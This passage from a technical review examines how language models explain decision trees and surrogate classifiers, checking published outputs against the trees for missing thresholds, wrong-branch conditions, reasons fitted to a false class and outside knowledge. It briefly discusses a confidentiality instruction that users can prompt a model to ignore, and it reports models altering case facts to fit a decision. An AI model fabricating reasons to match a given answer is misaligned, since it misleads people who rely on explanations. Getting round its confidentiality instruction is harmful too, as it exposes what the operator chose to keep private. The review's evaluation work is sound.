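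i = ⟨feature names, target values, confidence, c_t, x, r, Φ, ȳ⟩

The target values are the possible classes, c_t is the tree as text and ȳ is the class. As in LORE, x is the case, and r and Φ are its factual and counterfactual rules. LOREsa provides only the tree and the two kinds of rules, and the Explainer adds the rest.

The confidence is a single number, and the algorithm doesn't specify whether it comes from the black box or the tree. Their confidences can differ even when both predict the same class. The tree's fidelity isn't among the eight items, so the language models can't generate a warning for a user whose case ends at an unreliable leaf.

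The developers also mention that the Simplifier gets no information about the original classifier and therefore treats it as a decision tree. This could mislead a user who asks how the classifier works. If the classifier is a neural network, an answer that describes a tree is false, even if every split condition is right. Stating in the prompt that the tree only imitates the classifier might prevent this.

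The developers tested MAINLE on five public datasets: iris (150 cases, 4 features), wine (178 cases, 13 features), breast cancer (569 cases, 30 features), Adult (48,842 cases, 14 features) and credit approval (690 cases, 15 features). Iris and wine have three classes and the others have two. The black boxes were random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks.

They also tried four language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. They chose GPT-4o to write the example explanations because it did well in early experiments, and later used all four as judges. But it isn't certain which model wrote the main example, because the paper labels the conversation "gpt-4o-mini", while the slides for the developers' September 2025 talk label the same text "gpt-4o".

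Any component can be replaced if the new one accepts and returns the same information. To show this, the developers swapped the Translator for a program that goes through the nodes and joins the conditions with "and". The Simplifier then produced a very similar text, and they conclude that its output doesn't depend on how the raw explanation is worded. However, they print only one example, which calls three of the four measurements "high" and the other "moderate". Many different raw explanations could lead to such a general text.

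In that example, the simplified explanation gives a confidence of about 81%, which isn't in the raw explanation, so the Simplifier must have received it separately. The developers let users request the tree, so the Simplifier must also have access to that. Anyone checking the simplified explanation should compare it with all of this information, not just the raw explanation.

A company may not want to reveal its tree. MAINLE's developers divide information into three categories, which are private, available on request and given to every user. One line in the Simplifier's instructions specifies whether it may disclose the tree. In their demonstration, the Simplifier refused to reveal a tree marked as confidential.

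An instruction like this is weak protection, since users can often prompt a language model to ignore its instructions. Leaving the tree out of the Simplifier's prompt would be safer, but the Simplifier would then have less information for answering "what if" questions.

Serafim and colleagues acknowledge that the language models could make things up and that the surrogate could misrepresent the classifier, and they advise against using MAINLE in safety-critical settings. They say the surrogate did not misrepresent the classifier in their experiments, but this is hard to assess because they report no fidelity scores.

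### BoolXLLM: classify first, then explain

All the prompts so far include the class to explain. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) instead gives GPT-5.2 a set of rules and a case and has it work out the class.

The rules come from BoolXAI, a readable classifier, so there is again no black box. Unlike a tree, BoolXAI can use conditions such as "at least three of these five". A tree has to test the five features one at a time until three hold or three fail. This can happen in 20 ways, and each needs its own leaf, so the tree needs 19 splits.

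The prompt contains the rules, the customer's data and an instruction to classify the customer. The model must answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with three fields: the class, the rules that applied and an explanation. The explanation should use "business sense" and cover both the general patterns in the rules and this customer's result.

This design adds a task that the model can get wrong. If it misapplies a rule, it may write a coherent explanation of a class that BoolXAI never predicted. But the extra task could also reveal errors, because a program could run BoolXAI on the same customer and reject any explanation whose class doesn't match. The program could also check whether each rule the model lists applies. Comparing classes would be useless with the iris prompt because the model can copy the class from the question.

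Cheng and colleagues mention a consistency check that removes invalid output such as nonexistent features, but they don't describe a comparison of classes. Even a match would be limited evidence, because a model choosing at random between the two classes would match half the time. Cheng and colleagues argue that basing the text on explicit rules reduces the risk of invention, but they don't measure how often the text misstates a rule. The request for business sense makes additions likely, as the request for background knowledge did in the intrusion prompt.

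### Comparing the designs

| System | Input for the text | Source of the class | How the text expresses values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and iris templates | Path and nearby branches | Tree | Predefined words |
| Intrusion prompt | Whole tree and path | Stated in the prompt | Model's choice |
| Iris prompt | Whole tree | Stated in the prompt | Adjectives |
| MAINLE | Whole tree, factual rule and counterfactual rules | Stated by the user and checked with the black box | Mostly adjectives in the simplified explanation |
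| BoolXLLM | All the rules | Worked out by the language model | Model's choice |

The path is enough to explain why a case received its class, and it stays short as the tree grows. In scikit-learn's text format, each split takes two lines and each leaf takes one, so a tree with s splits has 3s + 1 lines. A complete tree with four levels of splits has 15 splits and takes 46 lines, and each path has four conditions. With eight levels, the tree takes 766 lines and each path has eight conditions.

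However, the path alone isn't enough to answer most "what if" questions, as the iris example showed, and it can hide a pattern that is visible in the whole tree. If the tree's rule is "at least three of five conditions hold", a path might show that the first, second and fourth conditions hold and the third fails. A language model given only this path can't infer that any three conditions would have been enough.

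MAINLE gives the language model both the tree and the extracted rules, which covers most questions but leaves the model to find the relevant part. Alternatively, code can pass each changed case through the tree and give the language model only the result. MAINLE suggests something similar when it proposes adding symbolic reasoning in future work.

Either code or a language model can write the first version of the text. Code can produce the same sentence every time, and developers can test it once for each kind of split. It can still contain bugs, though. In MAINLE's printed example, the rule-based Translator writes that sepal width "is 2.09" without saying "above" or "below", although it gives a direction for the other three conditions. A developer who finds such a bug can fix it for all future explanations, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. Code also gives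 evaluators a reliable text to compare with the simplified version.

But a template can be hard to read, which is why Ziems and colleagues replaced theirs. MAINLE with the rule-based Translator is a reasonable compromise, because code writes out the logic and the language model only has to make it readable. The Simplifier can still drop a condition, but the error can be traced to that step.

Adjectives are easier for non-experts to understand than thresholds, but the iris prompt leaves the cutoff for "high" to the model. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* instead assigns each adjective a fixed numerical range, which an expert can choose. Every explanation has two versions, one with adjectives and one with numbers. In an example about beer, a user who asks what "high" bitterness means is told that it is a value from 47 to 250.

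Fixed ranges make words like "high" checkable, but the ranges may not match the tree's thresholds. In an invented example, a tree splits bitterness at 60, so beers with values of 50 and 70 take different branches even though both are described as "high." A program could avoid this by setting the ranges from the tree's thresholds, but the same word might then mean different things in two explanations.

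BoolXLLM keeps the numbers but makes them simpler by using GPT-5.2 to suggest sensible thresholds before BoolXAI learns its rules. For the length of a phone call, GPT-5.2 suggested 400 seconds where the standard method had used 393. The rule itself then uses 400, which avoids the error of rounding only in the text and misstating the rule for calls between 393 and 400 seconds. Cheng and colleagues report no loss of predictive power from this change. A developer could restrict a surrogate tree to round thresholds in the same way and then measure how much fidelity it loses.

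## Single cases where the text can be checked against the tree

A reader who has both a decision tree and a text explaining it can check the text line by line. In 2024, Serafim and colleagues printed a tree and seven answers about a virginica flower with petals 6.3 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. Each answer came from a different version of the prompt, and three of the seven make a false claim about the tree.

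One false claim proves that a fault can occur, but it doesn't give an error rate. The researchers printed only one answer per prompt, designed one of the prompts to mislead, and reported almost nothing about the datasets they tried other than iris. All the answers came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the answers can't show whether current models still make the same mistakes, or how often.

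The faults in these answers, and in the ones MAINLE's developers published in 2025, are of four kinds: missing thresholds, conditions from the wrong branch, reasons made to fit a given class, and knowledge from outside the tree.

### A correct answer to a plain question

The simplest prompt contained the feature and class names, the tree, the flower's measurements and the question. GPT-3.5 answered that the tree chose virginica because the petal length was not 2.45 or less, the petal width was not 1.55 or less, and the petal width was above 1.70.

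Every step in the answer is right and in the correct order, including the redundant test at 1.55, so the answer meets even the stricter standard for describing the tree's procedure. It also repeats the 97.06% confidence from the question, a figure GPT-3.5 couldn't have checked because the tree in the prompt has only a class number at each leaf.

Serafim and colleagues agree that the reasoning is correct but object that a non-expert would find this answer no easier to understand than a drawing of the tree. They therefore changed the prompt to make the text more readable, and the next answer they print contains an error.

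### Lost thresholds

With a demonstration in the prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote that the tree classifies a flower as virginica when its petal length is above 2.45 and its petal width is above 1.55. This rule leaves out the split at 1.70, so it also covers some versicolor flowers.

The error is easy to miss because the two conditions are the first two on the flower's path, and the tree does classify the flower as virginica. Serafim and colleagues criticise this answer for its numbers and unnecessary complexity, but don't mention that the rule is false.

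After new instructions banned numbers, GPT-3.5 wrote only that both petal measurements were high. This removed the false rule but may not have corrected the misreading that produced it. Readers could not tell from the new answer whether GPT-3.5 was still overlooking the split at 1.70.

The same problem affects the nearly identical answer GPT-3.5 gave for a different text version of the tree. ChatGPT produced this version, and the paper doesn't print it, so readers can't confirm that it describes the same tree. In the paper's one answer about wine, GPT-3.5 attributed the classification to low colour intensity and high ash, and added that the tree had considered no other features. Serafim and colleagues call this answer coherent, but readers can't check whether it is true without the tree.

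In 2025, Serafim and colleagues used the same iris flower to demonstrate MAINLE. The paper doesn't print the surrogate tree, but it prints one of its rules and two simplified explanations. One explanation comes from the example conversation and the other from the test in which ordinary code wrote the raw explanation. Both have the same class and a confidence of about 81%, so they are probably based on the same rule.

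| Condition in the printed rule | Wording in the conversation | Wording in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length above 6.96 | Greater than a specific value | High |
| Sepal width "is 2.09" | Relatively high | Moderate |
| Petal length above 2.26 | High | High |
| Petal width above 1.08 | Above the necessary level | High |

Neither explanation gives a threshold, so a reader who learns that both lengths are "high" can't tell that the flower's petal length could fall much further than its sepal length without breaking the rule. The petals could shrink from 6.3 cm to 3 cm, but the sepals could shrink only from 7.3 cm to just above 6.96 cm.

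A petal length above 2.26 would not separate virginica from versicolor, because every flower that the 2024 tree classifies as versicolor has a petal length above 2.45. Calling this length "high" is also strange, since it suggests that long petals are one of the features that make the flower virginica.

The sepal width is a worse problem. The conversation describes it as above a threshold, so the condition printed without a direction is probably "above 2.09". All but one of the 150 flowers in the iris data would meet that condition, so "relatively high" is also misleading.

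The Simplifier may have used "moderate" because the raw explanation gave it no direction. The word suggests to readers that wider sepals could also change the class. The change from "relatively high" to "moderate" is weak evidence against the developers' claim that the raw wording makes no difference.

The user then asked what the class would be if the sepal width were low. The other three measurements are already known, so once "low" is given a number, the tree gives only one answer. The language model (GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini) instead replied that the class would probably change, and that it could be versicolor or setosa depending on the flower's other values.

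There are only three classes, so this reply rules out only virginica, and even that doesn't follow from the rule. A flower that fails one condition leaves the path, but it may reach another leaf with the same class. The 2024 tree, for example, has two virginica leaves. The reply also omits how narrow the sepals would have to be. If the condition is "above 2.09", the width would have to fall from 2.9 cm to 2.09 cm or less for the flower to fail it.

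### Conditions from the wrong branch

In 2024, Serafim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a borrowed demonstration and no ban on numbers. The model's explanation was that the flower's width of 1.8 was greater than the split value of 1.7 and its length of 6.3 was greater than the split value of 4.9.

The first comparison is on the flower's path, but the second isn't. The tree does split on petal length at 4.95, but only for flowers with a petal width of 1.55 or less. This flower is wider than that and never reaches the split. The only length test on its path is the one at 2.45. GPT-3.5 may have combined conditions from the tree's two virginica leaves, one of which requires a length above 4.95 and the other a width above 1.70. (Shortening 4.95 to 4.9 makes no difference for petals measured to the nearest millimetre.)

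Some automatic checks would miss this error. The tree classifies every flower with a length above 4.9 and a width above 1.7 as virginica, so the stated conditions guarantee the class. But they are stricter than the tree's own conditions, since the tree also classifies the paper's other example flower, with a length of 4.3, as virginica. To catch the error, a program would also have to compare each condition with the path, or test whether the class stays the same when a condition is relaxed.

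Serafim and colleagues comment only on the format of this answer, which copies the demonstration by putting values in brackets and using the term "split value". The numbers make the answer look more exact than those that use "high" and "low". They also make the error visible, whereas "its petal length is high" could have come from the same misreading without showing it.

### Reasons fitted to a given class

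In another test, Serafim and colleagues used the same flower and tree but gave GPT-3.5 the wrong class, asking why the tree had chosen versicolor with 97.06% confidence. GPT-3.5 answered that the petal length was high and the petal width was low, although it had called the same width "high" when the question gave the correct class.

The tree's width thresholds are 1.55 and 1.70, so a width of 1.8 isn't low by either one. GPT-3.5 also repeated a confidence that can't be right. If 97.06% is the leaf's confidence in virginica, its confidence in versicolor can be at most 2.94%.

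The explanation would be wrong even if the width were low, because Serafim and colleagues' remark that a width below 1.55 gives versicolor is false at this flower's length, as the grid of the tree showed. They made this mistake even though the tree is in their own paper. People who check such texts by eye may therefore miss errors even when the tree has only four splits, but a program that runs the changed flower through the tree would catch them.

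Serafim and colleagues conclude that the model didn't check the prediction and that it changed its "internal generation tendencies" to agree with the question. The answer supports the first conclusion, at least for this prompt. The second goes too far because they examined only one output and nothing inside the model. Their prompt also made an objection less likely, since it presented the class as a fact and asked for an explanation in terms similar to the demonstration. GPT-3.5 might have detected the conflict if they had first asked it which class the tree gives.

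False labels can also happen by accident, for example when a program swaps two class names. MAINLE's check against the black box protects the first explanation from a false label, but not the answers to "what if" questions, where the language model has to supply the new class itself.

No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests with a 2026 model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In that study, five language models explained unfavourable decisions using SHAP scores instead of trees. The models reported the decisions correctly, but the main features sometimes all favoured the person. In one dataset, a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to assign a student to remedial classes. For a third of the students in the sample, the three features with the largest scores all counted in the student's favour.

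Two models from Mistral AI then described some of these strengths as weaknesses. In explanations for students who had never failed a class, they wrote that the students' records showed past difficulties. With another dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had received few. Much as with the "low" petal width, the model changed a fact about the case to fit the decision.

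Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the two smallest models presented 51% to 59% of favourable features as reasons against the person, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 3%. The low figure may not carry over to trees, because a SHAP score's plus or minus sign shows the direction of a feature's influence, whereas a model that reads a tree has to work out which conditions apply.

### Knowledge from outside the tree

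Serafim and colleagues, who developed MAINLE, present a simplified explanation that says a flower's measurements match what is "typically seen" in virginica. The rule behind it describes how the surrogate tree classifies flowers similar to this one, not what virginica flowers typically look like. The tree would have the same rule even if the black box were wrong about the species.

The addition gives the reader a reason to believe that the classification is correct, although the reader only asked how the classifier reached it. This is harmless with a flower, but if a language model told a rejected loan applicant that their profile was typical of people who don't repay, the explanation would justify the bank's decision with a claim the tree can't support.

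A newer case shows that outside knowledge can even change the outcome. In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write step-by-step explanations based on the paths of a decision tree. They then trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on these explanations to predict a class and explain the prediction. The setup differs from the 2024 tests because the small model receives only the case's features, not the tree. But the paper prints the tree's path next to the model's text, so readers can compare the two.

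The tree classifies a 23-year-old patient as "non-diabetic" through a path of five conditions: glucose above 127.5, body mass index (BMI) above 29.95, a score for family history of diabetes above 0.434, BMI above 40.1 and diastolic blood pressure above 80. The language model's text includes all five conditions with the correct thresholds and patient values, but gives the class as "diabetic".

Yi and colleagues count this as a success because the patient did have diabetes and the model's medical knowledge corrected the tree's mistake. The answer is a better prediction than the tree's, but it would be wrong about the outcome if used to explain the tree. A checker that looked only at the conditions would still rate it fully correct.

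The text also presents a redundant condition as additional evidence. Any BMI above 40.1 is also above 29.95, so the two BMI conditions amount to one. The model's summary lists the high BMI as a supporting factor that was "noted twice". Yi and colleagues' prompts encourage this by asking which conditions support or oppose the classification and how one side outweighs the other, although a decision tree doesn't weigh evidence this way.

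Yi and colleagues also tried removing the medical knowledge. They replaced the feature names with labels such as "Feature_B" and the classes with numbered labels, and told the language model not to interpret the conditions. The text in the printed example consists of five correct numerical comparisons and a class label. A patient would learn nothing from such an explanation, but replacing the names would improve the iris tests, because GPT-3.5 may have learned from its training data that virginica flowers have large petals. It could then have called both measurements "high" without using the tree.

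## Automated counts of errors in the text, and ways to correct them

No one appears to have published an error rate for texts about LORE's trees. Measuring one would require many texts and a fixed rule for what counts as an error. The closest controlled test uses surrogate trees to explain simulated agents that move around a grid.

### A search-and-rescue team

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had language models explain why an agent made a particular move. In their main task, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms. The medic can rescue victims, and the engineer can remove rubble that may be hiding them. The researchers programmed the agents' three behaviours themselves, so they knew the real reason for every move. Under "Search", an agent explores every room before dealing with rubble or victims. Under "Rescue", it deals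 with them as soon as it finds them. Under "Fixed", it ignores both and follows a set route.

They trained a decision tree to imitate each agent with DAgger, a method that works in rounds:

1. Record what the agent does in the situations it meets, and train a tree on the records.
2. Let the tree choose the moves, which can lead to situations that the agent would have avoided.
3. Find out what the agent would do in those situations, add this to the records and train the tree again.

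Without the later rounds, one wrong move could take the tree into unfamiliar situations, where it would make more mistakes. The finished trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue task, but only 78% and 75% of the time in two other games. Each tree covers all of an agent's situations, unlike LORE's local trees. Like LOREsa, the system produces an explanation only if the tree and the agent choose the same action.

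A program then turns the tree's path into short sentences, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The researchers compared three inputs for GPT-4:

- **Decision path:** the conditions on the path and the agent's action.
- **Raw states:** the current situation and action, plus a sample of other situations and what the agent did in them.
- **Nothing extra:** only the current situation and action.

All three prompts also described the task and included worked examples. The researchers then checked GPT-4's explanations by hand for hallucinations, meaning false facts or faulty reasoning.

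*Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier version of the study with the same accuracy results, gives the hallucination rates as numbers. Across seven kinds of situation, the rate averaged 9% with the decision path (range 0% to 15%) and 32% with nothing extra (range 12% to 60%). The table shows four of the seven kinds.

| Behaviour and situation | Decision path | Raw states | Nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
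| Rescue, with a move that would also fit Search | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| Search, with the goal more than one move away | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Search, with the goal one move away | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| Fixed | 5% | 57% | 30% |

Raw states led to more hallucinations than no extra information in three of these rows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 made more cautious statements when it had less information. The raw states were also a small sample, with only five examples fitting into the prompt in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), the first version of the study. Current models can read far more, so this comparison is out of date.

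The tree may not be the only reason for the lower rates. The path prompt describes the rooms in English, while the other two encode them as rows of zeros and ones to save space. In the rescue task, the path prompt also includes a warning that the agent may not be acting optimally, which the other two prompts, as printed, lack. This warning could help a lot with the Fixed agent, whose moves serve no purpose. GPT-4 identified that agent's strategy in 80% of explanations when given the path, 5% when given raw states and none when given no extra information.

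The count also measures something different from text faithfulness. One worked example in the prompt lists 32 conditions from a path, most of them about where the engineer or the medic isn't. The human expert who wrote the explanation picked out the rubble in one room and inferred that the engineer was going there to remove it. A decision tree doesn't represent such intentions. An explanation could therefore contain no hallucinations, because it is right about the agent and its surroundings, but still omit conditions that the tree needs to reach its prediction.

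### Correct predictions from faulty explanations

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from the explanation it had written. They expected hallucinations to make the predictions worse, but found no significant correlation.

An explanation can contain no errors and still lack what a reader needs to answer a "what if" question. When a Rescue agent was one move from its goal, explanations based on the path contained no hallucinations, but only 40% of predictions were right. Without any added information, 12% of explanations contained hallucinations, but 65% of predictions were right. The path includes only the conditions behind the current action, so it gives little information about where the engineer will go after removing the rubble.

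For the Fixed agent, 57% of the explanations generated from raw states contained hallucinations, yet 65% of the predictions were right. GPT-4 identified that the agent kept moving north and south, but not why. Prediction accuracy alone would therefore overstate the quality of these explanations.

Hallucinations may still be harmful. Averaged over the seven situations, the path gave fewer hallucinations and more correct predictions (73%, compared with 54% for nothing extra). Each situation's accuracy figure comes from only 20 explanations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

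*MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023), an older system, doesn't use a tree. It is a language model trained to write an explanation directly from examples of a classifier's inputs and predictions. This resembles the raw-states prompt, except that MaNtLE is trained specifically for the task. A researcher can test an explanation by applying it to new cases and comparing the results with the classifier's predictions. If they differ, there is no tree to show whether MaNtLE found the wrong pattern or described the right one badly.

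### Seven steps through a tree

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five language models to imitate a seven-level decision tree, in order to measure how errors build up along a path. The models learned from 2,000 cases without seeing the tree, and the researchers tested them on 200 others. On the command "ANSWER", a model gave only the class. On "EXPLAIN", it listed each comparison on the path and then the class. It produced the answer and the explanation separately, so it couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the answer.

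The explanations reached the correct class in 97.5% to 99.5% of cases, but the answers were correct in only 45% to 52%, about as often as a coin toss would be. The models could find the right class by working through the comparisons, but not in a single step. Their explanations described the tree well but were a poor guide to how the models produced their answers.

Cahlik and colleagues then had the models write a short coded list of decisions first and base both the answer and the explanation on it. The two now gave the same class in at least 99.5% of cases. But both were correct in only about 72% to 88%, so the explanations had become less accurate. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the paper reports the accuracy of each step:

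| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 74.5% |

A small error rate per step is enough to produce this result. If each step were right 96% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would be right in 0.96⁷, or about 75%, of cases. The later steps were probably harder because the models had fewer training examples of them. Every training case passes through the root, but a full tree has 64 tests at the seventh level, which leaves about 31 cases for each.

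The explanations repeated every error in the coded list. When the researchers reversed some of its decisions, almost all the changes also appeared in the answers and explanations. Agreement between a prediction and its explanation is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because both may contain the same error.

These rates don't apply to systems like MAINLE, which put the tree in the prompt. The models also did much better with a simpler tree for mortgage applications, where 97% to 100% of the explanations, written in ordinary English, reached the correct class. The printed example has only four conditions. Still, scoring each split separately would be useful for MAINLE too, because it would show how deep a tree can be before the text becomes unreliable.

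### Language models against a causal algorithm

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a robot's decision. Unlike a decision tree, a behaviour tree controls a robot by working through checks and actions in order, and each action can change the situation for the next check.

In the main test, a robot shows a simulated user a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. The researchers ran the program once with a typical user and again with one trait changed, such as much higher frustration. They then asked why the robot behaved differently at the first point where the two runs diverged. The changed trait was a known cause, so a good set of explanations should include it.

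The algorithm changes one variable at a time, recalculates what the robot would have done, and keeps the changes that would have produced the other decision. If no single change works, it tries combinations. It found the altered trait in all 196 runs where the robot's behaviour changed. The language models received a description of the behaviour tree, the causal links between the variables and a log of the run.

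| Model and prompt | Found the altered trait | Runs with an invented variable |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Some of the invented variables were real names written wrongly, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "CompletionStatus", corresponded to nothing in the prompt. A program could catch both kinds by comparing every variable name in the text with a list of the real names.

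The comparison exaggerates the algorithm's advantage. The algorithm returned about ten explanations per run on average, and sometimes as many as 37, while one version of the prompt limited the language models to one reason. That reason could be a valid cause without being the altered trait. When Love and colleagues checked these single reasons against everything the algorithm had found, 59% of DeepSeek-R1's were valid, but only 4% of Phi-4's. The algorithm was also almost guaranteed a perfect score, because it searches a causal model built from the same tree and rules that control the robot. Both language models are small, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the task among several agents might work better.

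Still, their advice to find causes with an algorithm and use a language model only for the wording makes even more sense for surrogate trees, which are much simpler than this robot's program.

### Extracting claims and sending back the errors

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* describes a system that finds errors in a text and has a language model correct them. It explains random forests with SHAP tables, not decision trees. Each row of a SHAP table contains a feature, its value for this case, and a score that shows how strongly and in which direction the feature affected the prediction. Each narrative covers the four features with the largest effects. The simplest version of the system works like this:

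1. A language model called the Narrator writes a text based on the table.
2. A second component, the Faithful Evaluator, uses a language model to extract the text's claims. For each feature, it records the rank, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the value.
3. Ordinary code compares these claims with the table and lists the mismatches.
4. The Narrator receives the list and revises the text.
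5. The process repeats until the code finds no mismatches or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

In the paper's example, a text about a student contains three mistakes. It gives a score of 5 for going out where the table has 4, describes weekend drinking as a positive influence when it was negative, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. The system finds all three because each one corresponds to an entry in the table.

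The researchers tested the system on 100 cases from five datasets. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the original texts, and they chose the worst of four sets to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. The 100 texts contain 400 claims of each type, so the published accuracies can be converted into numbers of errors:

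| Type of claim | Errors at the start | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 38 | 12 | 4 |
| Sign | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The results for the separate datasets imply that two of the last three faulty texts had a pair of features in the wrong order and the third had a wrong value.

Texts about trees would probably have a different mix of errors. Almost two-thirds of the original errors concern rank, and a decision tree doesn't rank its features. The signs and values in a SHAP table are closer to the directions and thresholds in a tree, but the table has nothing like the "and" that joins the conditions on a path. The drop from 30 to 3 is good evidence that a language model can repair specific errors once they have been located, but it doesn't show how many would remain in texts about trees.

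More elaborate versions of the system did worse. One added a critic, another language model that told the Narrator how to fix each mistake. With the critic, the number of faulty texts fell only from 30 to 13 and then to 9. The paper reports one run of each version, so some of this difference may be chance. Another agent suggested ways to make the text flow better, and rank accuracy then fell on four of the five datasets. This agent could ask the Narrator to reorder sentences. Readers normally assume the first feature mentioned is the most important, so an edit for style could easily introduce a factual error.

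### Errors that the extractor misses

The comparison in step 3 is exact, but it relies on the claims the language model extracted in step 2. If the model misreads the text, the code compares the wrong claims and can report an error in a correct text or miss a real error.

The second kind is more dangerous because nothing flags it. Suppose a text wrongly says that a student's past failures improved their chances of passing. An extractor biased toward treating failures as harmful might record a negative effect, which matches the table, so the code would approve the text. Such mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when the same model serves as both Narrator and extractor, as in this study outside its ensemble experiments, because the model may misread a sentence in the same way it miswrote it.

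The extractors raised false alarms with every language model the researchers tried. The researchers didn't study missed errors because they couldn't realistically check every text that passed by hand. They justify this with an earlier validation in which a GPT-4o extractor raised false alarms but missed no errors. That is reassuring about GPT-4o on those texts, but the new study used other models. The extractors also weren't fully consistent. The researchers report 31 faulty texts at the start in one place and 30 in another, although the texts were the same.

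The system misses some errors because of what it counts as a claim. If a text says that a student had "many" absences, the extractor can leave the value blank, and the scoring formula treats a blank as correct. A Narrator could therefore improve its score by replacing wrong numbers with vague words. The system also has no entry for general knowledge. One of the printed texts adds that many failed classes indicate low educational engagement, which isn't in the SHAP table, so the code has nothing to compare it with.

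Repeated revision makes missed errors harder to see. If 30 of 100 texts are faulty and the extractor overlooks three, it flags the other 27, and the Narrator corrects them all. The system then reports no errors, but three faulty texts remain, and further rounds won't help because those texts have already passed. The final count in such a study comes from the same kind of extractor that guided the revisions, so it includes only the errors the extractor can still find.

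The researchers tried to improve the extraction by having five language models read each text and taking a majority vote. This helped four of the five models they tested as Narrators. If each extractor misread 5% of claims independently, at least three would misread the same claim only about 0.1% of the time, but several are likely to misread the same ambiguous sentence. In the study's example, the extractors disagreed about which of several features a text presented as most important.

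Researchers could take texts they know to be correct, change some of the claims, and count how many of the changes the extractor misses. For a text about a decision tree, a program could make the changes, for example by replacing "above" with "below" or changing a threshold from 1.70 to 1.55.

### Auditing every number

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, make extraction easier by requiring the text to include its numbers. They trained a small language model to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses would improve a student's chances of going to a four-year college, and to explain the estimate. The explanations are based on neither a tree nor a SHAP table. They use a ledger that starts with the average effect, adds or subtracts a contribution for each important feature or pair of features, and ends with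 a remainder that these don't explain. For one student, the ledger has these entries, which are changes in the probability of enrolling:

| Entry | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average effect | 22.9 |
| Attends a private school | −4.6 |
| Above-average mathematics achievement | −4.1 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +3.8 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +3.1 |
| Mathematics achievement combined with school climate | −1.6 |
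| Remainder | +2.0 |
| Estimate for this student | 21.5 |

A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turned thousands of these ledgers into prose to serve as training examples. Every text had to pass an audit with four layers:

1. The ledger adds up, the text gives each cited feature's value and contribution, and every number in the text comes from the ledger.
2. The cited features are ones that really influence the estimate.
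3. The recommendation to take or skip the courses matches the estimate.
4. The text doesn't recommend the courses to students they would harm.

If a text failed the audit, the system repaired it until it passed. About 7,300 texts went into the training data. The researchers then used the audit to score the small model's own explanations, without repairing them. On data from a national survey of students, 98.8% of these explanations passed, and none contained an invented number.

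A text can pass the audit and still be wrong, because the check on numbers compares the text with a ledger that the small model also writes. If the ledger is wrong, a text that repeats it accurately still passes, just as the explanations in the seven-step experiment repeated the errors in the coded list. Pan and colleagues tested this with simulated students whose true effects they knew. When they trained the small model on the true effects, its estimates followed them closely. When they trained it on a realistic statistical model's estimates, it reproduced that model's errors in equally fluent prose. Similarly, a text can describe a surrogate tree accurately (text faithfulness) even when the tree is a poor match for the classifier (fidelity).

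The system also restricts the larger model to reporting the ledger and the recommendation, plus set phrases derived from the fitted model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". This prevents additions like the claim that a flower's measurements were typical of its species. Developers could do the same for a tree by allowing only statements that code has already checked.

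This makes the explanations harder to read. The printed explanation for the example student has eleven numbers in one paragraph, most of them with four decimal places. A school counsellor might be able to follow it, but MAINLE's developers removed numbers from their explanations because non-experts struggle with them.

### Using these checks on a tree

Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, start with a set of counterfactual cases, which are versions of one case, altered so that the classifier puts them in a different class. A language model suggests rules that describe the changes, and generated code checks each rule by counting how many of the cases fit it. For example, if the bank grants ten altered versions of a loan application, the code might find that eight have an income above 900.

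Counting with code is more reliable than asking a language model for an estimate, provided the code tests the right condition. But the count measures only how common a change is. For example, the eight applications might also ask for smaller loans, in which case a higher income alone may not be enough.

A program can answer that question exactly for a surrogate tree. The extractor would record the feature, direction and threshold of each condition in the text, how the conditions are joined, and the predicted class. Code would then apply the checks for text faithfulness described earlier, and would reject GPT-3.5's false rule for virginica, which left out the iris tree's threshold at 1.70.

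The code could also send the writer a counterexample, such as a flower with a length of 6.3 and a width of 1.6, which fits the rule but which the tree classifies as versicolor. This is more helpful than a message that the width is wrong, because it shows which flowers the text is wrong about and points to the missing threshold. *ReasonX*'s constraint solver could find such a flower automatically.

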